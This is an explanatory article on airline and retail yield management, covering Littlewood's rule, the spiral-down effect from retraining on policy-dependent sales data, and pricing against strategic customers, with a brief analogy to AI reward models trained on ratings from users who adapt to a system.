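# Strategic customers in yield management, and what they teach about AI systems trained on behaviour that reacts to them

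## How yield management works and what a strategic customer is

Yield management, also called revenue management, is the practice of setting prices and availability over time for a fixed, perishable stock, such as airline seats or hotel rooms, to maximize revenue. Airlines developed it in the 1970s and 1980s, and hotels, car rental firms, cruise lines and clothing retailers later adopted it. Software makes most routine decisions. It forecasts demand from past bookings, works out which prices to offer, and repeats the calculation as new bookings arrive.

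Customers learn how these prices move, and some time their purchases accordingly. A strategic customer forecasts the seller's future prices and availability to decide whether to buy now or wait. A myopic customer buys as soon as the price is below what the product is worth to them. Most pricing models assume myopic customers, because strategic ones turn the seller's calculation into a game between seller and buyer. AI developers face a related difficulty when they train a system on the behaviour of people who are adapting to it.

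### From overbooking to continuous repricing

An empty seat is worth nothing once the plane has left, and the airline cannot add seats to a flight that turns out to be popular. Carrying one more passenger costs almost nothing, so nearly any fare is better than an empty seat. But a seat sold cheaply in March can't be sold in May to a business traveller who would have paid three times as much, and the airline has to decide in March whether to sell the seat or hold it, without knowing whether that traveller will come. *An Introduction to Revenue Management* (van Ryzin and Talluri, 2005) describes the scale of this problem for a large airline, which runs thousands of flights a day between hundreds of thousands of pairs of places and sells tickets for each pair at dozens of prices, hundreds of days ahead.

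Before 1972, almost all quantitative research on airline reservations concerned how far to oversell flights, because passengers could cancel or fail to turn up without penalty, as McGill and van Ryzin (1999) recount in *Revenue Management*. Then BOAC, a forerunner of British Airways, began to offer lower "earlybird" fares to people who booked at least 21 days ahead. Discount and full-fare passengers now shared a cabin, so the airline had to decide how many seats to keep back from the early bookers. No fixed percentage suited every flight, because booking patterns varied with the season, the weekday and the route. Ken Littlewood of BOAC addressed the problem in a 1972 paper, *Forecasting and control of passenger bookings*, which introduced the idea of maximizing a flight's revenue instead of its passenger count.

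American Airlines built the first large automated system on this idea. After the United States deregulated air fares in 1978, new carriers such as People Express charged 50% to 70% less than the major airlines. American could afford to match those fares only on seats that would otherwise fly empty. So it capped the number of cheap seats on each flight and sold them with conditions that most business travellers could not meet, such as buying 30 days ahead and staying for a minimum period. A fare class is a price with its conditions of sale, and the airline opens or closes each class as the flight fills.

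People Express went from a profit of $60 million in 1984 to a loss of more than $160 million in 1986. Its chief executive blamed American's yield management. It is somewhat uncertain how much the finished software, DINAMO, contributed, because accounts differ on when it was fully running. Van Ryzin and Talluri say January 1985, whereas the historian Guillaume Yon, in *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing*, dates the first two-fare optimizer to 1982 and the full system to 1988, after People Express had failed.

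By the late 1980s airlines could manage up to 26 fare classes on a flight, up to a year before departure. Hotels had to adapt the method, since a guest who takes a room for only the busiest night of a festival may displace one who would have stayed all week. Discount airlines such as easyJet instead dropped most fare conditions and raised and lowered a single price for each flight.

Large carriers are moving towards finer and faster price changes. Fortune's *Delta moves toward eliminating set prices in favor of AI* (2025) reported that Delta Air Lines used AI for 3% of its fares and planned to reach 20% by the end of that year. Delta says the software, made by a company called Fetcherr, assists its analysts by giving them recommendations. *AI is coming for the cheap seats on busy flight routes* (Constantin, 2026) reported that by July 2026 airlines were using AI to reprice seats in real time,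 and that fewer bargains were left on busy routes.

### Littlewood's rule

Littlewood's rule covers the simplest case. A flight has two fares, a high fare p₁ and a low fare p₂, and the customers for the low fare come first. Suppose x seats remain and someone asks for a low-fare ticket. If the airline accepts, it earns p₂ for certain. If it refuses, it will sell the last of those x seats at the high fare only if at least x high-fare customers turn up later. Writing D for the unknown number of high-fare customers, the airline should accept when

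p₂ ≥ p₁ × P(D ≥ x).

The right-hand side shrinks as x grows, because a tenth high-fare customer is less likely than a first. The protection level is the number of seats the airline holds back from low-fare sale for customers who may pay more. The best protection level is the largest x for which the expected high-fare revenue from the xth seat still exceeds the low fare. If demand can take any value, not just whole numbers, the best level is the point where the chance of selling the next seat at the high fare equals p₂/p₁, the ratio of the low fare to the high fare.

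An invented flight has 20 seats, a high fare of $250 and a low fare of $110. The number of high-fare customers is equally likely to be any whole number from 0 to 9, and there are enough low-fare customers to fill every seat the airline offers them. The ratio of the low fare to the high fare is 0.44.

| Seats protected | Chance that the last protected seat sells at $250 | Expected revenue from that seat | Expected revenue of the flight |
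|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | $2,200 |
| 3 | 70% | $175 | $2,470 |
| 4 | 60% | $150 | $2,510 |
| 5 | 50% | $125 | $2,525 |
| 6 | 40% | $100 | $2,515 |
| 9 | 10% | $25 | $2,335 |

The fifth protected seat brings in $125 on average, more than the $110 the airline would get by selling it immediately at the low fare. The sixth brings in only $100. So the airline protects five seats, slightly more than the 4.5 high-fare customers it expects on average, and sells at most 15 at the low fare. This maximizes expected revenue, even though at least one protected seat will be empty on half of all flights.

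With more than two fares, the protection levels are nested, meaning that each one reserves seats for a fare class and all higher classes. Van Ryzin and Talluri give the example of 30 seats sold at $100, $75 and $50, with 12 seats reserved for the top class and 22 for the top two classes together. Nesting ensures that the airline never refuses a $100 customer while it still has seats for a $50 one. Most airlines have computed these levels with approximations that apply Littlewood's rule class by class.

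### Letting the price itself move

Protection levels ration seats at prices fixed beforehand. Gallego and van Ryzin (1994), in *Optimal Dynamic Pricing of Inventories with Stochastic Demand over Finite Horizons*, studied a seller who can change the price at any moment. The seller has n items and a time t in which to sell them. Customers buy at random moments, and the average rate of sales falls as the price rises. For one convenient shape of demand, in which the rate falls exponentially with the price, the best price has an exact formula:

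p(n, t) = J(n, t) − J(n − 1, t) + 1.

Here J(n, t) is the most revenue the seller can expect from n items in time t, so the difference between the two J terms is the value of having one more item in stock. The 1 is the price a seller with unlimited stock would charge, and all prices are measured in units of it. In one of their numerical cases, where the seller would make ten sales on average at that price, the formula gives a price of 3.40 when one item remains, 1.24 when ten remain and 1.00 when twenty remain. The price falls gradually as time passes without a sale and jumps after each sale, because the stock has become scarcer.

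Gallego and van Ryzin also found that changing the price over time adds surprisingly little revenue. In the same case, keeping the best single price throughout lost at most 5.5% of the revenue, and less than 1% once the stock exceeded twelve items. That result assumes that the seller knows the demand curve and can set a separate price for each flight. Airlines have a limited set of fares, and demand shifts from day to day and season to season. Gallego and van Ryzin concluded that yield management is mainly a way to follow those shifts, by opening and closing fares to imitate a changing price. The gains therefore depend on how well the seller estimates demand from customers' behaviour.

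### The assumption about demand

Both models assume that demand doesn't depend on the seller's policy. In Littlewood's model, the same number of people want the high fare whether or not the low fare is open. Gallego and van Ryzin let the current price affect current sales, but past prices, expected prices and the pricing rule have no effect on who comes, when they come or what they are willing to pay. Customers can violate this assumption in three different ways.

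Some customers take the cheapest fare that is open without forecasting anything. A business traveller who meets the conditions of a discount ticket will buy it, and a tourist who finds the discount gone may pay full fare. American's conditions kept the two groups apart fairly well at first, but the separation weakened as airlines added flights and fares. It weakened further once low-cost carriers sold tickets without conditions and websites showed every price side by side. Boyd and Kallesen (2004), in *The science of revenue management when passengers purchase the lowest available fare*, worked out how the standard models change as that separation breaks down.

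A seller can correct for this behaviour if it can measure it. Suppose that, on the invented flight, one in four customers who are refused a $110 ticket would buy a $250 ticket instead. Refusing a low-fare customer is then worth more to the airline, so the best protection level rises from five seats to seven. If the share were above 44%, the airline should never offer the low fare. But van Ryzin and Talluri remark that airlines often made up plausible numbers for this share instead of measuring it.

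Strategic customers consider future prices when deciding whether to buy now. Suppose a traveller values a trip at $200 and the open fare is $180, so buying now gains them $20. They think there is an even chance that a $110 seat will be open next week, and they will stay at home if it isn't. The cheaper seat would gain them $90, so waiting has an expected gain of $45, and they wait. A myopic customer, who considers only today's price, would buy now if they valued the trip equally. The strategic customer's decision depends on what they expect the airline to do, so a new pricing policy, once travellers notice it, changes how many of them buy at a given price today. If the seller also anticipates this change, predicting the result requires an equilibrium analysis.

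Gallego and van Ryzin acknowledged that they had left out strategic customers, and argued that this does little harm where people buy on impulse or prices hardly move. Van Ryzin and Talluri added that many customers lack the time or information to plan their purchases, but that planning matters more for expensive and durable goods, such as a car at the end of its model year.

The remaining group is buyers who change their behaviour to influence what the seller learns. For example, a company that books the same hotel every week might turn down a rate it would gladly pay, because the hotel's software will record the refusal and offer a lower rate next time. Unlike a traveller who waits for a sale that will come anyway, the company gives up a good purchase to cause a price cut. The tactic is worthwhile only if the buyer returns often and has a visible effect on the seller's estimates. One holidaymaker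 among thousands has no reason to try it, unless the seller sets prices for each person.

### Deploy, observe, refit, redeploy

Such reactions are more serious than a one-off forecasting error because of how these systems run. A reservation system may have to handle thousands of transactions a second, so it does not evaluate each request from scratch. The airline computes protection levels in advance and loads them, and the system checks whether the requested class is open. The airline then re-estimates demand from the bookings made under those levels, computes and loads new levels, and repeats the cycle.

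The records in this loop depend partly on the earlier settings. When a fare class closes, the system stops recording sales in it, even if more people want tickets. McGill and van Ryzin describe statistical methods that practitioners have long used to estimate this missing demand. These methods account for customers whom a limit turned away, but they do not by themselves identify customers who bought a cheap ticket and would have paid more. An airline that counts those customers as low-fare demand will protect fewer seats for higher fares next time. Repeated over many rounds, this mistake can produce the spiral-down effect, a steady fall in protection levels and revenue.

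One reasonable argument for ignoring strategic behaviour is that past sales already include the effects of customers' waiting, so a model fitted to them may predict well without representing the waiting. Van Ryzin and Talluri accept this argument for small adjustments to a familiar policy, but not for large changes, which give customers reason to behave differently. They add that even accurate predictions can trap a seller in what they call a "bad equilibrium". For example, a shop that cuts prices every January finds that its customers are very sensitive to price then, and its software recommends another cut. The customers may be sensitive only because they have learned to wait for January. Steady prices might earn more if customers believed they would last, but the shop has never tried them, so it has no sales data to test this.

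AI developers run the same loop. In machine learning, a policy is the rule a deployed system uses to choose its actions. Examples include an airline's table of protection levels, the procedure a video site uses to pick the next recommendation, and the trained network that turns a user's question into a chatbot's reply. For many chatbots, the developer also trains a reward model, a second model that learns from human choices or ratings to score the chatbot's outputs. For example, people might pick the better of two replies to the same question, and the developer trains the reward model to predict their picks. The developer then trains the chatbot to produce replies that score highly, releases it, and may collect new ratings from people who have grown used to it.

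The reward model plays roughly the same role as the airline's demand forecast. Each is an estimate based on what people chose under an earlier policy, and each shapes the next policy. If people have adapted to the system, or are trying to steer it, their choices no longer simply reveal what they want. An airline that misreads its customers can still measure its revenue, but an AI developer usually has no separate way to measure at scale the real quality of a reply, which the reward model stands in for.

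## Why retraining on past sales can drive revenue down

*Models of the Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management* (Cooper, Homem-de-Mello and Kleywegt, 2006) shows that when an airline re-estimates demand after every flight, its protection levels can get steadily worse even as its records grow, and high-fare sales and revenue fall with them.

Retraining on past sales can drive revenue down when some customers are flexible, meaning they would pay the high fare if they had to but take the low fare whenever it is open. Suppose an airline opens slightly too many low-fare seats on one flight. Some flexible customers buy those seats instead of high-fare ones, so recorded high-fare sales fall. The airline's software then forecasts less high-fare demand for the next flight and reserves fewer seats for high-fare customers. With more low-fare seats open, even fewer flexible customers pay the high fare,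 so the forecast falls again and the cycle repeats.

None of these customers needs to forecast anything, so the airline's data can mislead it even if nobody ever waits for a better price.

### A small example

*The Spiral-Down Effect in Revenue Management*, a master's thesis by Eijken (2009), gives a version simple enough to check by hand. A plane has 60 seats, and exactly 50 customers, all flexible, want to fly each time. The fares are 400 and 100, so the airline earns most by never opening the low fare. It starts that way, with all 60 seats protected.

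After each flight, the airline records its high-fare demand and applies Littlewood's rule to the whole history. At these fares, the rule means protecting enough seats to cover the recorded high-fare demand on at least 75% of past flights. The airline records 50 high-fare customers on the first flight, so it then protects 50 seats and opens the other ten at the low fare. The first ten customers take them.

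| Flight | Seats protected | High-fare sales | Low-fare sales | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60 | 50 | 0 | 20,000 |
| 2–4 | 50 | 40 | 10 | 17,000 |
| 5–16 | 40 | 30 | 20 | 14,000 |
| 17–64 | 30 | 20 | 30 | 11,000 |
| 65–256 | 20 | 10 | 40 | 8,000 |
| 257–1,024 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |
| 1,025 onwards | 0 | 0 | 50 | 5,000 |

The decline slows because the protection level drops only once the newest, lowest records make up three quarters of the history. By flight 257 revenue has fallen by 75%, although all 50 customers would still pay 400 if they had to. By flight 1,025 the airline expects no high-fare sales and makes none, so comparing forecasts with sales would reveal no problem. Further retraining would not change the forecast, and machine-learning theorists call such a forecast performatively stable.

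This spiral happens only when the plane has spare seats. With exactly 60 customers, the airline keeps whatever protection level it started with, from 0 to 60, good or bad. With more than 60, the level rises until everyone on board pays the high fare, as long as the airline also counts the people it turns away.

The revenue loss can be much smaller. Eijken also simulated a 100-seat flight with about 100 customers, half of them flexible, and a low fare worth 70% of the high one. The best protection level was 58 seats. Under one common forecasting method the level fell to zero, but this cost only about 7% of revenue. Most of that loss came within the first five flights.

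### Why the records mislead

Let L be the protection level and X the number of customers that the airline records as high-fare demand on one flight. Let G(L, x) be the probability that X is no more than x when the airline protects L seats. The airline mistakenly assumes that this probability is H(x), whatever L is. It estimates H from past values of X and then applies Littlewood's rule, choosing L so that H(L) = 1 − p₂/p₁, where p₂ is the low fare and p₁ the high fare.

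The airline protects L₀ seats on the first flight and records a number X₁ drawn from G(L₀, ·). It uses X₁ to update its estimate of H and compute a new level, L₁. The next record, X₂, comes from a different distribution, G(L₁, ·). Each decision changes the distribution of the next record, but the airline pools all the records as if they came from the same one.

In an earlier conference paper with the same title as the 2006 article, Kleywegt, Cooper and Homem-de-Mello (2004) point out that "demand for high-fare tickets" is not a well-defined quantity here, because it depends on what else is on sale. They also describe the case in which the airline's method is right. G no longer depends on L if there are no flexible customers, all low-fare customers arrive first, and the airline can count every high-fare customer, including those who come after the plane is full.

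Repeated adjustment is harmless when the assumptions about customers hold. In *Revenue Management Without Forecasting or Optimization*, van Ryzin and McGill studied a method that makes no forecast and instead raises or lowers the protection levels according to how often certain groups of seats have filled in the past. They proved that these levels converge to the best ones under the standard model of demand.

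### When more data makes the decision worse

Kleywegt and colleagues illustrate the failure with a 100-seat plane, a high fare of 1 and a low fare of 0.7. Customers arrive at random in three waves, each averaging 50 people. Discount customers, who will buy only low-fare tickets, come first. Flexible customers follow, and full-fare customers, who will buy only high-fare tickets, come last. The airline correctly expects an average of 150 customers in total, but it wrongly believes that an average of 75 discount customers come first, followed by an average of 75 full-fare customers.

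At these fares, Littlewood's rule is to protect enough seats that high-fare demand fits within them 30% of the time. If that demand averages 75, this means protecting 70 seats. But if the low fare closes before the flexible customers arrive, they will pay the high fare too, so about 100 people are available to fill the protected seats. With an average of 100, the rule gives 95 seats, which is the true optimum. The arrival rates imply the following revenues, in units of the high fare.

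| Seats protected | How the airline reaches this level | Expected revenue |
|---|---|---|
| 95 | Correct model of customers | about 97 |
| 70 | Wrong model, never updated | about 91 |
| 0 | Wrong model, updated on recorded sales | about 71 |

Using the wrong model once costs about 6% of revenue, but updating it loses more. Kleywegt and colleagues simulated an airline that starts by protecting all 100 seats and adjusts the protection level after each flight based on how many high-fare tickets it sold. In ten runs of the simulation, the level spiralled down over some 2,000 flights to its worst possible value, zero protected seats.

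Once the airline has cut the number of seats it protects for high-fare customers to 70, discount customers take the other 30. The airline can then sell at most 70 high-fare tickets, even though about 100 people would buy one. Its records show no more than 70 high-fare sales on flight after flight, so 70 protected seats seem to be enough, and the airline lowers the number a little. When it protects fewer than about 50, the low fare is still open when the flexible customers arrive, so they start to buy low-fare tickets and high-fare sales fall further.

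More data doesn't help, because the airline is estimating the wrong quantity more and more precisely. An airline that kept its wrong model and never retrained it on sales would have earned about 91 per flight, compared with about 71 for the one that kept retraining.

### Repairs and what they assume

The oldest fix is to correct for sales lost to closed fares and full planes. This would work very well on the 100-seat flight. An airline protecting 70 seats would record about 100 requests for high-fare tickets instead of 70 sales, and using Littlewood's rule it would then protect 95 seats. But real airlines have to estimate those requests, and the correction still misses flexible customers who bought low-fare tickets. On Eijken's 60-seat flight, the airline already counted every customer, and revenue still fell by 75%.

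Airlines therefore also try to estimate buy-up, the tendency of customers to pay a higher fare when the lower one is closed. Fiig, Isler and colleagues show in *Optimization of mixed fare structures* how to use such an estimate without replacing the existing optimizer. In their example, six fares from $1,200 down to $200 have no conditions, so everyone buys the cheapest one open. If that is $600, about 77 people buy, and the airline earns about $46,100. Opening a $400 fare attracts about 27 more people, but the original 77 now pay $400 as well, so revenue falls to about $41,500, a loss of $172 for each extra customer. Fiig and colleagues enter −$172 in the optimizer in place of the $400 fare, and the optimizer keeps that fare closed.

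In a simulated airline network with no conditions on any fare and no competitor, forecasts that allowed for buy-up raised revenue by about 16%, and adjusting the fares as well brought the total gain to about 35%. The share of seats filled fell from 85% to 74%. When a second airline competed using the old methods, the total gain was about 20%, partly because travellers could often find the lowest fare open on one airline or the other.

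These gains are large because the baseline was an airline already suffering from spiral-down. They also depend on a good estimate of buy-up, which Fiig and colleagues assume the airline can get from a separate model. Van Ryzin and Talluri remarked that airlines often made this number up. A rough allowance for buy-up may not be enough. When Eijken added one to the standard method for setting protection levels, the spiral weakened but did not disappear.

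A more thorough repair is to model each customer's choice directly. Kalyan Talluri and Garrett van Ryzin published the standard version in 2004. Instead of forecasting separate demand for each fare, the airline estimates the probability that a customer will pick each ticket from any given set of open fares. It then opens the set S that maximizes

R(S) − V × Q(S).

Here R(S) is the expected revenue from the next customer, Q(S) is the probability that this customer buys anything, and V is the value of keeping one more seat for later. A low fare can raise the chance of a sale and still lower the total by taking buyers away from a higher fare, an effect the spiralling airline leaves out.

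Vulcano, van Ryzin and Chaar (2010), in *Choice-Based Revenue Management*, tried the approach on data from a major US airline's flights between New York and Florida. They gave each flight and fare i a score, vᵢ, based on its price, arrival time and departure day. In their model, the probability that a customer chooses i is

P(i) = exp(vᵢ) / (1 + Σⱼ exp(vⱼ)),

where the sum covers all the options the customer is considering and the 1 stands for not buying from this airline. Fitting the model means finding how much weight customers give to price and to each of the other features.

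The main difficulty was that the airline recorded bookings but not people who looked and left. An hour without a sale might mean that nobody came, or that someone came and disliked the prices. Vulcano and colleagues handled this with a standard statistical method that alternates between estimating how many unseen customers there probably were, given the current weights, and refitting the weights as if those customers had been in the data.

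They then simulated customers from the fitted model and compared ways of setting seat limits. Limits that took customers' choices into account raised average revenue by 1.4% to 5.3%, depending on the market, though in some cases the margin of error included zero. The larger gains persisted when the estimated weights were off by about 25%. But the simulated customers followed the fitted model, so the test could not show how well the method works if the model itself is wrong.

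Vulcano and colleagues also had to assume that each customer considered all of the airline's flights that day between one pair of airports. They left out their samples of competitors' fares because the data were so incomplete that including them made the estimates worse. More fundamentally, the model assumes that customers choose among today's options and that their preferences stay the same when the airline changes its policy. The model therefore can't distinguish someone who decides to come back next week for a lower fare from someone who has decided not to travel.

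### Forecasts inside a large airline

*Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) is based on unusually full access to the pricing system of a large, unnamed US airline. The airline provided two years of data on about 300,000 flights and 470 domestic routes, including prices, bookings, website searches, internal forecasts and the optimizer's code.

The optimizer derives from Littlewood's rule, and its code has barely changed in 25 years. It sets each flight's seat limits without accounting for the airline's other flights or its competitors' prices. It also treats all future demand as arriving in a single later period. These simplifications tend to make it undervalue seats and sell them too cheaply. About 91% of customers bought the lowest fare open to them, so the flexible behaviour that causes spiral-down is at least plausible here, although we can't tell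 from this figure how many would have paid more.

At the airline, the pricing department draws up a menu of fares, the revenue management department forecasts demand, and an optimizer combines the two to set the price. The departments' decisions often conflict. According to the revenue management department's own demand model, raising the lowest fare on the menu would have increased revenue in 98% of the sample. The optimizer still offers that fare when a flight has plenty of empty seats. In 11.7% of observations, it allocated seats to fares that no longer existed because its menu was outdated.

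The revenue management analysts respond by inflating their forecasts. A higher forecast makes the optimizer hold back more seats, which pushes prices up. Forecast demand was on average 15% above actual demand, and the gap was nearly 25% about three months before departure and 8% in the last week. The adjustment appears to work partly, since the department's own model found that 38% of flights still had prices that were too low, but the share would have been 98% if every flight had sold at its lowest listed fare.

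This bias runs in the opposite direction to spiral-down. Hortaçsu and colleagues did not test whether protection levels would spiral down if the analysts stopped intervening, but their findings suggest one reason an airline can use a flawed loop for decades without its revenue collapsing. Analysts who suspect prices are too low can override the forecast, even if they never repair the model.

Correcting only one part of such a system can lower revenue. Hortaçsu and colleagues re-estimated demand on 39 routes where the airline had no nonstop competitor, then simulated changes to each department's decisions. In the simulations, removing the fares that the airline's internal model marked as too low cut revenue by about 5%, because that model was wrong. Making the forecasts less inflated also reduced revenue. Inflating them further helped slightly, but the bias had to grow by more than half to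 raise revenue by even 1%. The analysts had a reason not to go that far, since the airline also judges them on forecast accuracy.

Hortaçsu and colleagues also simulated a single optimizer that used unbiased demand estimates and accounted for its own future price changes. Revenue was 14% higher than under the existing system. They could run the simulation only on routes with at most two flights a day, because the calculation becomes unmanageable on busier routes. The extra revenue came largely from business travellers, who faced higher fares close to departure, while leisure travellers gained from lower fares earlier.

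## The equilibrium when customers wait for a lower price

The flexible customers in spiral-down respond only to the fares on offer. Strategic customers also respond to the fares they expect later, so an expected cut next month can reduce sales today.

### Competing with one's own later prices

The economist Ronald Coase described the problem in 1972, with land as an example. A landowner with no rivals would like to sell first to the people who will pay most, then cut the price to reach everyone else. But land bought next year is almost as good as land bought now, so buyers who expect the cut will wait for it. Promising not to cut the price doesn't help, because buyers know the owner will gain by cutting it once the keenest buyers have bought. Coase argued that the price falls at once to the cost of supply if the owner can change it continuously.

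Jeremy Bulow argued in 1982 that the same reasoning covers goods with a limited life, provided people buy them infrequently. In *Strategic Capacity Rationing to Induce Early Purchases*, Liu and van Ryzin (2008) count clothing, sports equipment and household appliances among such goods. A seat on a particular flight is similar, since a traveller needs only one and it is just as useful if bought later. But the limited number of seats and the departure date both help the seller.

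The owner in Coase's example lacks commitment, the ability to credibly promise to follow an announced policy even when departing from it would later be more profitable. In such cases, economists usually look for a rational expectations equilibrium, in which customers correctly forecast the seller's policy and that policy is the seller's best response to customers with those forecasts.

### A two-period example

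Suppose a seller has plenty of stock, no costs and two periods to sell in. Each customer wants one item, and customers' values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Both sides discount the second period by a factor of 0.8, so a customer with value v who buys then at price p₂ gains 0.8(v − p₂), and the payment is worth 0.8p₂ to the seller. Revenue below is per customer.

If customers are myopic, everyone with a value above the first price p₁ buys immediately. The remaining values lie between 0 and p₁, so the best second price is half of p₁, and half of the remaining customers pay it. Total revenue is

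p₁(1 − p₁) + 0.8 × p₁²/4 = p₁ − 0.8p₁².

This is highest at p₁ = 0.625. The second price is then 0.3125, and revenue is 0.3125.

Strategic customers compare the two periods. Let v be the value of a customer who is indifferent between buying now and waiting, so that

v − p₁ = 0.8(v − p₂).

Customers with higher values buy now, because delay costs them more. The rest wait, and the seller's best second price is again half of the highest remaining value, v/2. Customers foresee this. Substituting v/2 for p₂ gives p₁ = 0.6v, so the seller can charge the indifferent customer only 60% of what the item is worth to them. Revenue is

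0.6v(1 − v) + 0.8 × v²/4 = 0.6v − 0.4v²,

which is highest at v = 0.75. The prices are 0.45 and 0.375, and revenue is 0.225.

A seller who could commit to prices in advance would do better by charging 0.5 in both periods. Customers would gain nothing by waiting, so half of them would buy immediately, and revenue would be 0.25. No other pair of committed prices earns more, because an early purchase is equivalent to buying two products, the item next period and the benefit of having it sooner. In today's money, the first is worth up to 0.8 to customers and the second up to 0.2. With evenly spread values, the best price for each product is half of its maximum, or 0.4 and 0.1. The early price is their sum, 0.5. The late price is 0.4 in today's money, which is 0.5 when the customer pays it.

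Nancy Stokey established the general result in 1979. *When Is Price Discrimination Profitable* summarizes it as showing that charging different prices over time is not optimal, even for a seller who can do so, under reasonable assumptions about costs and preferences.

| Customers and prices | First price | Second price | Buy early | Buy late | Revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic customers, best prices | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 37.5% | 31.25% | 0.3125 |
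| Strategic customers, commitment | 0.5 | 0.5 | 50% | 0% | 0.25 |
| Strategic customers, no commitment | 0.45 | 0.375 | 25% | 37.5% | 0.225 |
| Strategic customers, prices meant for myopic ones | 0.625 | 0.3125 | 0% | 68.75% | 0.172 |

The last row describes an optimizer fitted to customers who had not yet learned how its prices move. It forecasts revenue of 0.3125. Even a customer with the highest value, 1, gains only 0.375 by buying early but 0.55 by waiting, so nobody buys early. Revenue is 45% below the forecast and 24% below what the seller could have earned in equilibrium. A seller that still assumes customers are myopic would have to conclude from these sales that nobody values the item at 0.625 or more, although 37.5% of customers do.

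The loss grows gradually if customers learn one by one. With prices of 0.625 and 0.3125, the seller earns an average of 0.3125 from each myopic customer and 0.172 from each strategic one. A constant price of 0.5 earns an average of 0.25 from either kind, so the falling prices earn more until about four in nine customers are strategic.

A commitment to hold the price is hard to sustain because the seller can raise revenue once by breaking it. Suppose customers believe that the price will stay at 0.5, and half of them buy. The seller can then cut the price to 0.25 and sell to half of those who remain, raising total revenue from 0.25 to 0.30. If customers expect the same cut next season, none will buy at 0.5.

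*Becoming Strategic* (Aflaki, Feldman and Swinney, 2016) asks whether customers benefit from strategic behaviour and would choose it. In this example they benefit as a group. Their average gain, after discounting, is 0.109 if they are all myopic and 0.163 in the equilibrium without commitment. But customers with values between 0.3125 and 0.625 are worse off. They buy late in both cases, but pay 0.375 in the equilibrium instead of 0.3125, because customers with higher values are also waiting, which gives the seller less reason to cut the price.

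### More opportunities to cut the price

More price changes help a seller whose customers are myopic, because it can charge more groups of customers close to the most they will pay. But each additional change gives strategic customers another price cut to wait for. The results below repeat the two-period calculation with more periods, keeping the discount of 0.8 from each period to the next.

| Periods | Revenue, myopic customers | Revenue, strategic customers, no commitment | Opening price for strategic customers |
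|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.313 | 0.225 | 0.45 |
| 3 | 0.333 | 0.206 | 0.41 |
| 5 | 0.344 | 0.182 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.345 | 0.160 | 0.32 |

Besanko and Winston (1990), in *Optimal Price Skimming by a Monopolist Facing Rational Consumers*, found this pattern in a model of a monopolist launching a new product. Prices still fall over time, and the customers who value the product most still buy first. But at any stage, with the same customers left, the price is lower if those customers are strategic. The seller's profit also falls as the number of periods grows.

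Besanko and Winston also found that a seller could lose a lot by charging strategic customers the prices that suit myopic ones. Liu and van Ryzin put the loss at up to 60% of profit in Besanko and Winston's examples. The loss is similar in the five-period version of the example above, where the best prices for myopic customers are about 0.69, 0.47, 0.31, 0.20 and 0.10. At these prices, strategic customers buy nothing in the first two periods, and revenue is 0.083, about 55% less than in equilibrium.

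Coase's extreme result requires very frequent price changes and no final date. If selling never has to end and the discount stays at 0.8, the opening price in the example settles at 0.31 and revenue at 0.155. If the seller can also change its price about 22 times as often, a customer who waits for the next change loses only 1% of the gain, and the opening price falls to 0.09 and revenue to 0.045. The airlines now adopting AI software are paying for the ability to reprice quickly, which in this model reduces the seller's revenue.

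A deadline changes this. Suppose customers in the two-period example lose nothing by waiting. They all wait until the second period, but the seller then has no further chance to cut the price, so it charges 0.5 and earns 0.25, as much as with full commitment. Berbeglia, Sloan and Vetta (2019), in *The Finite Horizon, Undiscounted, Durable Goods Monopoly Problem with Finitely Many Consumers*, proved a more general result. With a fixed end date, no discounting and a finite number of customers, a seller without commitment earns at least as much as one that commits to a single price, and at most the price of one item more.

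Perishable stock therefore gives airlines some protection from Coase's problem, but it doesn't guarantee steady prices. In *Managing Strategic Buyers* (2009), Hörner and Samuelson studied a seller who has limited stock and a deadline but cannot commit to future prices. With one item and few buyers, the seller keeps the price too high for anyone to accept until the very end, then cuts it sharply to a level still above cost. With many buyers, the price falls continuously, as in a Dutch auction, where the first person to accept the falling price wins. If the seller has several items, the price also jumps after each sale.

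### The risk of a sell-out

Limited stock discourages waiting, because a customer who waits may find nothing left. If q is the chance that the item is still available in the second period, a customer who is indifferent to risk buys early when

v − p₁ ≥ 0.8q(v − p₂).

At the prices meant for myopic customers, 0.625 and 0.3125, nobody buys early if the item is certain to be available later. Once the chance of finding it later drops below about 68%, the customers who value it most start to buy at 0.625. Some sellers hold back stock to create this risk, and Liu and van Ryzin worked out when doing so is profitable.

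Competition between customers has the same effect. Choi, Kwon and Min (2025) modelled someone reselling one event ticket in *Dynamic Pricing of an Expiring Item under Strategic Buyers with Stochastic Arrival*. The seller announces a full schedule of prices in advance and prefers to sell sooner. Buyers arrive at random and don't mind when they buy, but another buyer may get there first. If few buyers are likely to arrive, each can wait with little risk, so a constant price is nearly optimal. If many are likely to arrive, they buy almost as soon as the price drops below what the ticket is worth to them, for fear of losing it. They then behave much like myopic customers, so a steady discount works well. A patient seller does best by keeping the price high and cutting it sharply at the end.

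In *Optimal Pricing of Seasonal Products in the Presence of Forward-Looking Consumers*, Aviv and Pazgal (2008) calculated the cost of ignoring strategic behaviour when stock is limited. In their model, a seller has a fixed quantity of a fashion item and changes the price once during the season. Customers arrive at random, as in Gallego and van Ryzin's model, and value the item less as the season goes on. The seller can either announce the size of the discount at the start or decide it later, once it knows how much stock is left.

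Across many combinations of these conditions, a seller that treated strategic customers as myopic lost up to 20% of its revenue, and announcing the discount in advance raised revenue by up to 8.32%. In the two-period example, which has unlimited stock and no decline in values, the loss is 24% and the gain is 11%.

### Who is willing to wait

The two-period example gives every customer the same discount of 0.8, but in practice patience varies. Su (2007), in *Intertemporal Pricing With Strategic Customer Behavior*, modelled a seller with limited stock and customers who arrive throughout the season with different values and different costs of waiting. Su showed that whether the seller should raise or lower prices over the season depends on which customers are patient.

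The price should fall over time if high-value customers are less patient than low-value customers. High-value customers then pay the high price early, and low-value customers are willing to wait for the cut. If high-value customers are more patient, the price should rise, because a falling price would give them a reason to wait while low-value customers gave up. Stokey had already found that her single-price result has an exception when customers' values are related to how heavily they discount the future.

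Su also found that waiting sometimes helps the seller. Low-value customers who wait compete for the remaining stock, so high-value customers are more likely to miss out if they wait too, and will pay more to buy early.

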